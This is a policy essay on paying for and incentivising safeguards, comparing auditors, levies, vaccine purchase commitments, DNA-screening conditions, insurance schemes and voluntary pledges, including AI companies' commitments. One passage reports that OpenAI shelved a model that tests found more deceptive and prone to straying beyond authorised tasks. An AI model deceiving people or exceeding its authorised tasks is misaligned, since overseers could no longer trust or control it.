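
*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested this. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers worked with the state's regulator, which assigned auditors to about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, paid those auditors from a common pool and had some of their readings checked.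 The auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the regulator made all the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much the common pool would have achieved without the checks.

The FRONTIER Act would have the largest AI developers hire their own verifiers, as the factories in Gujarat originally hired their auditors. The verifiers would have some reason to be honest, since they could lose their federal licences. It would be safer if developers paid into a fund and the Commerce Department assigned the verifiers.

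The existing levies have other safeguards. Oil companies fund the compensation scheme, but governments manage it and a formula fixes each company's bill, so a company cannot bargain over what it owes. At WHO, independent experts review the projects that the influenza manufacturers' money would fund. An AI office should also send any fines to national treasuries, so it has no financial reason to find fault.

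None of this protects the office from governments that want to shield their own companies. The United States and China would have seats on the body that sets the budget, and either could try to cut funding for an investigation into one of its developers. A budget fixed for several years at a time would make that harder.

### Signs that the money is missing

A one-year grant for a permanent task is the easiest mismatch to spot. The grant may pay for equipment or a report, but few good investigators will leave a secure job for a post that could end in twelve months, and the director will spend much of the year looking for the next grant. The planner should check whether the money will last as long as the duty.

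The phrase "within existing resources" is harder to judge, because organisations sometimes have slack. It is believable when the text also specifies which work will stop. If the UN General Assembly asks for a new report and cancels an old one of the same length, the staff can probably manage. When the Assembly only adds work, as it increasingly does, the staff must neglect something, and no member state has taken responsibility for deciding what.

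Some plans include a careful cost estimate but don't identify who will pay. The estimate of $10.5 billion a year for pandemic preparedness was public before the Pandemic Fund opened, but no government had agreed to pay a particular share. American law has a similar weakness. Since 1995 the Congressional Budget Office has had to estimate what many bills would cost US states and cities, and members of Congress can object if a large cost comes without funding. But a simple majority can overrule the objection, and the states and cities must then cover the cost themselves. The AI incident office would have the same problem if its founding treaty put the cost at $200 million and only invited "interested states" to contribute.

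## Make the task worth a company's while

Dues and levies can pay for a public office, but many safeguards have to operate inside a company, which normally pays for them itself. Suppose an AI developer's model has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $100 billion | $5 billion |
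| Yearly gain from the safeguard | 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million | 0.1% × $5 billion = $5 million |
| Yearly cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Result | $80 million better off | $15 million worse off |

The company is worth $5 billion, so it can lose no more than that, even if the disaster bankrupts it. Other people bear the remaining $95 billion in losses. The company therefore declines the safeguard, even though the benefit to society would be five times the safeguard's cost. To change the decision, an incentive must supply the missing $15 million a year.

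Economists call this limit on liability the judgment-proof problem, because a court judgment does not help victims if the company has no money left. A company can make the problem worse by borrowing from lenders who get paid before victims do, or by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

In this example, a company worth $20 billion would break even on the safeguard. The largest AI developers are worth far more than that, but they could also cause a disaster too large for them to pay for, and victims may be unable to prove whose model harmed them. If victims had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, a company rich enough to pay the full $100 billion would expect the safeguard to save it $10 million a year in damages, so it might well decline the safeguard too.

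Nobody can measure the chance of such a disaster precisely, but in this example the safeguard is worth its cost to society if the original chance is above 0.04 per cent, a fifth of the assumed figure. A planner should work out this break-even point before asking anyone to pay for an incentive.

### Promise to buy the product

Vaccine makers face a similar gap. A factory big enough to supply poor countries is expensive, and once it exists, buyers can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none. Under an advance market commitment, donors promise a price before the company builds the factory.

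In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the terms. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of those doses for ten years earned the same share of the $1.5 billion as a bonus on its first sales. In return, it agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose on top of the bonus.

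In 2010, Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million doses a year, 15 per cent of the expected need, so each could earn a bonus of $225 million. The bonus of $3.50 a dose doubled the price of about the first 64 million doses from each company, roughly a fifth of the 300 million each had promised in total. The size of the bonus depended on promised capacity because, if donors had paid a bonus on every dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

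By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, which were receiving more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it saved 700,000 lives. But donors might have bought the vaccine anyway, so that figure does not measure what the special contract achieved.

The three economists estimated the contract's own effect by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison involves only two vaccines, and all three economists had helped to design the scheme. They concede that they cannot know what would have happened without it.

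Evaluators who reviewed the commitment for Gavi after it ended in 2020 concluded that it had expanded supply and probably raised coverage. But they found no evidence that it had sped up the development of new vaccines, and thought demand might have been high even without it.

Médecins Sans Frontières is more critical. It argues in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that poor countries needed an affordable price rather than an invention, because a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000. Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the AMC's money, yet shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

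MSF also argues that the price was too high. Kremer and colleagues reply that underpaying is the worse mistake. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 per cent risk that companies would refuse the lower price. They admit that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50. Gavi reports that the Serum Institute of India, a late entrant, has since agreed to supply its vaccine for $2.

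The commitment probably got existing vaccines to children sooner, but it is weak evidence that a promise to buy can produce a new invention. The method suits products that a donor can test and count, such as vaccine doses or protective masks. It works poorly for a safeguard inside an AI company, because the company delivers nothing to the donor. A government could pay the missing $15 million, but that would reward the company that creates the risk, and other companies would ask for the same.

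### Attach conditions to public money

A government can also make a safeguard a condition of money it already spends. US government guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA was voluntary when first issued in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 framework for research grants with a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027.

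Anyone who receives federal money for life science must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a certified supplier must check its customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through screening software that NIST has verified. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that the software has not authorised.

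The penalties fall on the researchers, who can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole university. This gives universities a strong reason to check where their staff buy DNA, and suppliers a reason to get certified.

The incentive is only as large as the supplier's profit from federally funded laboratories. If screening leaves a supplier $15 million a year worse off, certification is worthwhile only if those laboratories bring in at least $15 million a year in profit. The policy gives a supplier that sells only to private buyers no reason to screen, and NTI points out that nothing requires it to.

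*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes American experts who welcome it but see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about orders too short to fall under the screening rule. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy is also partly an unfunded mandate. NIST must write the standards, verify the software and test suppliers, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

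Some of the companies want a law that covers everyone. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA makers asked Congress for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA makers have a commercial reason to ask, since a law would end the advantage of competitors that save money by not screening. Two bills are before Congress, and NTI wants legislators to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

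### Keep outsiders out of the market

A group of states can make a safeguard a condition of selling to their citizens. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol. Its members banned imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside the treaty in 1990, and later banned exports to them. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Countries outside the treaty were exempt if they could show they were obeying its limits.

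The bans become more powerful as membership grows. At first an outsider loses only a few customers, but once most countries belong, it can trade only with the few still outside. The bans were probably one reason South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electronics, joined in 1992. Every UN member has now joined.

The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that the trade measures were central to the treaty's success. It is hard to tell how much they contributed, because almost no country stayed outside the treaty long enough to suffer from them. Chemical companies also found substitutes at a tolerable cost, and the Multilateral Fund paid poorer countries to switch.

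The treaty's members decided in 1993 that it was not feasible to also ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent. A customs officer can find the gas in a refrigerator but can't tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board.

A trade rule for AI would run into the same difficulty. An importing government can test a model for dangerous abilities before allowing it on the market, but it can't tell from the model alone whether the developer stored it securely or ignored warnings during training. To check this, the government would need inspectors inside the company or a certificate from another government it trusts.

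Trade pressure can work without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules on synthetic DNA may spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. A small country could not count on the same response, since a supplier might stop selling there rather than comply.

### Require insurance

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can pay, and compulsory insurance raises that amount. Suppose the law makes the developer in the opening example carry $15 billion of cover for harm to others.

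1. Without the safeguard, the insurer expects to pay 0.2% × $15 billion, or $30 million a year on average.
2. With the safeguard, it expects to pay half that, or $15 million.
3. If the insurer can see that the safeguard is in place, it can lower the premium by $15 million.
4. The company adds the $5 million it gains by protecting its own value. The total is $20 million, exactly what the safeguard costs.

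The third step is the uncertain one. If the insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, it charges both the same premium, and the gap stays at $15 million.

Insurance can make a company less careful. A company worth $5 billion would have to pay for a $3 billion accident itself if it had no insurer to pay instead. Shavell (2005) concludes more generally, in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, that compulsory cover tends to encourage care when insurers can observe it and to discourage care when they cannot. The requirement can also shut out companies with few assets, he adds, even when their work is worth doing.

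The Price-Anderson Act has required American reactor operators to buy private insurance since 1957. Private companies had been reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could cost more than they owned and insurers would cover only part of it. According to Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, private insurance was available at the time only up to $50–65 million, and the federal government guaranteed further compensation.

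Congress later replaced most of that guarantee with a pool. An operator now buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's 95 or so reactors owe up to roughly $158 million per reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers, about $15.5 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

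The pool is better at compensating victims than at rewarding caution. Every owner pays the same amount per reactor, whoever caused the accident, so a careful operator saves nothing on its contribution. But the arrangement gives each owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. No American accident has needed the second layer. Federal inspections and the fear of losing an expensive plant also encourage care, so the record alone doesn't show how much the insurance contributed.

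European states that follow the Paris Convention on nuclear liability use three layers of compensation. Tran gives the minimum amounts as €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state where the reactor stands, and €300 million from the member states together. The total of €1.5 billion would cover less than 2 per cent of the $100 billion disaster in the example.

### Insuring AI

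Insurers have started to cover some AI risks and exclude others. Tran notes that major insurers are piloting policies for financial losses from chatbots that make things up, and that insurers at Lloyd's of London have developed products for AI. But in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let an insurer remove generative AI claims from a business's ordinary liability policy.

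Insurers can manage the risk of a chatbot promising a customer the wrong refund, because the loss is small and easy to measure. Catastrophe cover is much harder to provide. The $15 billion of cover that one developer would need in the example is about as much as the whole American nuclear pool can raise. If insurers would provide only $2 billion, the safeguard would lower the premium by $2 million, and the company would still be $13 million short.

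Developers could form a pool of their own, as reactor owners did, but someone would have to decide who is liable. Nuclear law makes the reactor's operator responsible regardless of who was at fault, so victims know whom to sue. AI has no obvious equivalent. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's freely available model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local victims can sue the local company, but it may be too small to pay. It is unsettled whether they could recover anything from the American developer.

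It would probably make sense to hold frontier developers liable for catastrophes involving their models. There are few of these developers, they know their models best, and they have more money than most of their customers. The argument is weaker when a developer has released a model for anyone to download and modify, because the developer can no longer see or control what users do with it.

Compensation is even harder when damage crosses borders. Until the late 1980s, Europe's nuclear states belonged to two separate treaty systems, and an accident in a country under one system did not automatically create liability for damage in a country under the other. Tran warns that a global AI scheme requiring high insurance cover could exclude countries with weak insurance markets, and that public backing could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits. Tran deliberately does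 not propose a design, because rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding agreement unlikely soon.

A more modest proposal would help insurers estimate losses from an AI catastrophe. Insurers usually set prices using past claims, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe they could learn from. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government adapt a yearly exercise from terrorism insurance.

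After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required certain insurers to offer businesses cover against terrorism and promised to pay most of the losses above a threshold. Each year the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack, and all but the smallest of these insurers must estimate the total losses and how much they and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants would cost more than $240 billion.

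The terrorism programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run, so an AI version would probably be good value. But it would estimate only how much a disaster would cost, and insurers also need to know how likely it is. Suppose insurers agreed that a particular AI disaster would cost $100 billion. The expected loss would be $200 million a year if the annual chance was 0.2 per cent, but only $20 million if it was 0.02 per cent. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that one AI disaster could set off others across the world, which a single scenario might miss.

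The government should be more cautious about copying the financial guarantee. Insurers pay no premium for the government's backing of terrorism insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A free guarantee for AI would give insurers less reason to check a developer's safeguards, because taxpayers would bear the largest losses.

Regulators can also offer leniency. In November 2026 a White House task force urged agencies to allow at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This costs little and may bring out information that inspectors would never find. But a company might use the time to put off repairs, so regulators should make leniency conditional on fixing the fault by a set date.

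### The state behind the incentive

| Incentive | What the company wants | Who can provide or withhold it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised purchase | Guaranteed sales | Governments or foundations, with courts to enforce the contract | The safeguard is not something anyone can buy |
| Condition on public money | Publicly funded customers | The government that provides the funds | The company sells mainly to private buyers |
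| Market access | Customers in particular countries | The governments of those countries | Inspectors can't see the safeguard, or the market is too small to matter |
| Compulsory insurance | A lower premium | Insurers, under a law that requires cover | Insurers can't judge the safeguard or provide enough cover |

All four depend on states. Even a private foundation that promises to buy vaccines needs courts to enforce the contract. In a plan, the claim that no authority can compel a company usually means that no global authority can. A developer in California must still obey Californian and federal law, and it needs permission from other governments to sell in their countries.

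A company is harder to enlist when its own government protects it, owns it or does not want to act. Other governments must then use what they control, such as access to their markets, their own purchases, or exports of chips and equipment the company needs. If the company needs none of these, they have to bargain with its government.

### Choosing an incentive

The first step is to estimate the gap, meaning the safeguard's cost minus the company's own gain from it. The next is to find someone who controls something worth more than that to the company each year. A contract's worth to the company is the profit it brings in, not the sales. A health ministry that buys $100 million of services a year from a developer earning a 10 per cent margin controls only $10 million of the developer's profit, too little to close a $15 million gap. Two such ministries that set the same condition control $20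 million, which is enough.

If the gap is small, one large customer may be able to close it by setting a condition, and the company's concern for its reputation may help. If the gap is too large for any group of customers to close, the company's own government can require the safeguard by law, or a large market such as the EU can make it a condition of sale. Compulsory insurance is worth adding where insurers can inspect the safeguard and provide enough cover to affect the premium.

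Sometimes the gap is larger than the company's profit. Suppose the safeguard in the example cost $90 million a year and the company earned $50 million. Society would still gain $10 million from the safeguard, but the company would lose $85 million on it and would probably close if it had to pay. The government could cover the gap if the company's work was valuable enough, as with a vaccine that no one else makes. Otherwise the government should let the company close, because it profits only by leaving other people to bear the risk.

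Whoever sets a condition must be able to enforce it. A ministry that depends on a single vaccine maker can't credibly threaten to stop buying from it, so it should find a second supplier before setting conditions.

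## Test how far voluntary pledges can be relied on

When nobody can or will set a condition, planners can only ask companies to act. In July 2023, the White House asked seven AI companies to promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, because Congress had passed no law requiring it.

There are five main ways of asking.

| Method | How it works | What keeps a member honest | What happens to one that quits |
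|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A company announces what it will do | Critics who compare the promise with the result | Often nothing |
| Disclosure | A company publishes figures in a standard form | Investors and journalists who compare it with its rivals | People may ask why the figures stopped |
| Peer review | Specialists from similar companies inspect it | Embarrassment in front of people it respects | It loses anything that insurers or regulators have tied to the reviews |
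| Certification | An outside body checks it against a standard and grants a label | The certifier can withdraw the label | It loses customers who insist on the label |
| Orchestration | An international body supports a willing intermediary, which recruits companies | The intermediary's rules, if it has any | It loses recognition and support |

*International Organizations as Orchestrators* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2015) describes orchestration, in which an international body that cannot command companies works through an intermediary that shares its aims, such as a business association or a charity. The body offers the intermediary money, expertise or official recognition, and the intermediary tries to influence the companies. The UN's environment programme, for instance, convened the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to cut the emissions they finance. To keep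 that promise, the banks would have to influence their clients. Every step is voluntary, so the UN could withdraw its support from the alliance but could not give a bank orders.

### Responsible Care

The main trade association of the American chemical industry launched the Responsible Care program in 1989. Public trust in the industry had fallen sharply, partly because of the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, together containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and through the 1990s the association expelled nobody for falling short.

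King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used government data on toxic releases from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. The comparison had three steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
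2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release, and compared this with what it did release.
3. They averaged the results for each company's plants and tracked the change from year to year.

Toxic releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members did not improve faster than non-members. In two of the four main statistical models, they improved more slowly. The other two models, which control for fixed differences between companies or plants, showed no significant effect. These two are a weak test because they depend on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

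Companies with high emissions for their size and sector were also more likely to be members. They had the most to gain from a shared good reputation, and outsiders could not easily tell careful members from careless ones. Lenox (2004) discusses this as one of three common problems in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*: poor performers join to hide their record, members shirk after joining, and companies outside free ride on the industry's better reputation.

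King and Lenox could not assign membership at random, and members may have reported their releases more thoroughly than non-members. The study also leaves out accidents, which the codes were partly meant to prevent. It is still strong evidence that signing up was not enough.

By 2002 the industry had tightened the programme, replacing the codes and introducing a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since concluded that effective schemes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

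### Peer review in nuclear power

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could ruin all of them.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, described how INPO's inspections worked in 2010. About 20 inspectors visited each site every two years. Some were permanent staff, and others were on loan from utilities other than the one being inspected. They spent two weeks on site and several more preparing and reviewing their findings.

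Once a year, INPO's president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out a grade for every site, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. INPO had last given a 5 in the late 1980s.

Two outside bodies gave utilities more reason to care about these grades. INPO reported serious problems to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could shut a plant down. The utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, charged lower premiums to sites with good grades. It also required each utility to stay in INPO or prove that it had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried to leave.

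At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspections and the NRC's power to close plants complemented each other. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep at work, and were not satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

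Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s, and workers' exposure to radiation has fallen. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO's own account, in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, puts the personal involvement of chief executives first among the reasons for its success. That involvement probably matters a great deal, but executives have more reason to take part when a bad grade can raise their insurance premiums or prompt the regulator to intervene.

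INPO does not publish its grades, so the public cannot judge whether it is strict enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has also questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

INPO now has trouble recruiting newcomers. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Many of these companies have not yet built anything, so they may join before it matters. But the NRC also plans to inspect power plants less often, and its chair has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the regulator steps back because peer review works, it will weaken peer review, which depends partly on the regulator's oversight.

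*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for AI companies. AI shares some of those industries' advantages, since there are few frontier developers and a disaster at one would hurt the rest. But the developers compete much harder for customers than electricity companies did, so they have more to lose by letting a rival's engineers inspect their work. They also have no shared insurer that requires them to join an industry safety body, and no American agency can yet shut down a frontier model as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor.

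### Climate targets that ended in 2020

Companies' climate targets, unlike the chemical codes, usually contain a number and a date. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that about 84 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a climate target in 2025. Most current targets fall due in 2030 or 2050, but an earlier set has already come due.

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies worldwide with emissions targets for 2020, using data from CDP, a charity that collects companies' environmental reports. They counted only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of either the company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

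| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting it | 320 | 30.7% |

The Finnish airline Finnair announced in 2017 that it would cut its carbon intensity by about 17 per cent between 2013 and 2020. In 2020, its financial statements omitted that target and included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

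Some companies that dropped a target had replaced it with a tougher one, but others were probably hiding a failure. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome for dropped targets that set an absolute limit on emissions, and 63 per cent of those companies would have missed them. If the same was true of all 320 companies that dropped targets, then about 290 of the 1,041 companies fell short, or 28 per cent instead of 8.5 per cent.

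Only 26 of the 88 companies that missed their targets acknowledged it in their sustainability reports. Three received press coverage for the failure, and all three had admitted it themselves. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, the tone of news coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals after a company missed its target. Yet companies' ratings and news coverage had improved when they first announced the targets.

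Headlines reported the missed targets of two of the three companies in the news, FedEx and Kraft Heinz. Their shares did about 4 and 6 per cent worse than expected over the following days, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest a company may do better to drop a target quietly than to admit missing it.

The companies reported their own emissions, and a company that met its target might have cut just as much without one. With only 88 declared failures, the researchers could also have missed a small penalty. Even so, a company deciding in 2021 whether to admit a failure risked little by keeping quiet.

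More encouragingly, companies whose emissions got more news coverage dropped fewer targets and met them more often. Scrutiny may be the reason, but well-known companies differ from obscure ones in other ways.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The alliance started in 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members promised to bring their lending and investment into line with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets, but the alliance could not fine a bank that fell behind.

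The largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in the weeks around New Year 2025, after Donald Trump's election. Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership breached antitrust law, which forbids companies to collude, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Canadian banks followed. In April the alliance loosened its guidance on climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), but HSBC and Barclays still left that summer. In August the steering group asked the remaining banks to vote on whether the alliance should stop having members, and it closed on 3 October 2025. Its guidance is still available to banks.

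A bank that left lost the right to call itself a member. Staying carried a real risk of investigations and lawsuits, which pushed banks away from the pledge. ESG Dive (2025) reported that an alliance for asset managers had suspended its work earlier in 2025, soon after its largest member, BlackRock, left.

The alliance's closure may have done less harm to the climate than it appears. *Business as Usual* (2024), by the economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, found that European banks with net-zero commitments had not reduced their lending to high-emitting sectors relative to banks without them. Soon after the alliance closed, researchers at the London School of Economics found that 61 per cent of the banks they assessed had no policy for encouraging high-emitting clients to change (TPI Centre, *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report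 finds*, 2025). That survey did not isolate the effect of membership, so it does not show whether the alliance changed what banks did.

### What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. By the following summer, sixteen companies had made them. The commitments included having outsiders test models before release and protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

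*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half the available points, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Nobody outside a company that scored zero can tell whether it broke its promise or has good security that it prefers not to describe.

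At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Each framework was to define the level at which risks would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. The pledge let each company set its own thresholds, so a company could publish on time and still choose lenient ones.

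Vague wording also caused disputes. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model but did not publish the safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians called this a breach of the Seoul commitments, while Google said it was honouring them. The commitments included no deadline that could settle the matter.

Lawmakers have since made several of these promises binding. California's SB 53 now covers publishing a safety framework, New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January, and the EU AI Act covers testing and security. The promise to stop if the risk is too high remains the weakest, because the company itself writes the framework that California can hold it to.

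### What one AI company can do alone

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, while Anthropic improved its security and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted it, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

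A developer has the most control over the danger from its own models. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. If one of them eliminates its own risk, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year falls from 4.9 to 3.9 per cent. That reduction is worthwhile, but most of the original danger remains because it comes from the other four.

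A company that stops on its own can do little to delay the date when somebody builds a dangerous model. If the leading developer is two months ahead of its closest rival and stops for a year, the rival gets there only two months later than the leader would have. If the company that stops is not in the lead, the date may not change at all. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

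Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much smaller figure for this delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a simulation with the project's model in which dangerous capabilities arrived a median of 2 to 3 days later, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers kept working while the training run waited, so the company could make up much of the lost time.

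The waiting period looks more useful. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

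In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

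OpenAI gave up a planned launch and withheld the finished model, which protects the public from that model. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and judged the results. If it had decided to release the model anyway, its standards would not have given any outsider the power to object.

The best argument for such steps is that others may copy them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. His account would be hard to check, and it is one executive's description of a strategy that also helps his company recruit.

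Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee, provide somewhat better evidence. Anthropic committed to them in the autumn of 2026 and has begun working with some. Amodei says the White House has since urged similar steps across the industry. It may have had its own reasons, but legislators find it easier to require a measure that one company has already shown to be workable. Lifland, who thinks Anthropic's measures are far too small, also sees value in practising the waiting period before it matters more.

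Lifland and Amodei disagree about how far voluntary pledges can be relied on. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks developers need many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. On that view, a delay by one company is useful mainly as a signal that an agreement is worth negotiating. A six-week delay that sets the company back by days is a rather weak signal, though it is stronger than a promise that requires no sacrifice.

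### When a pledge is worth relying on

Four conditions separate the pledges that held from those that did not. The ratings are rough.

| | Measurable promise | Outside checker | Cost of leaving | Credible threat of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | No | No | Small | Some |
| INPO | Yes, a grade for each site | Partly: peers, with the regulator inspecting too | High, through insurance | Yes |
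| Climate targets for 2020 | Yes | Rarely | Almost none | Rarely |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Partly | No | Less than the cost of staying | Pointed the wrong way |
| AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 | Mostly not | No | Small | Yes, and some became law |

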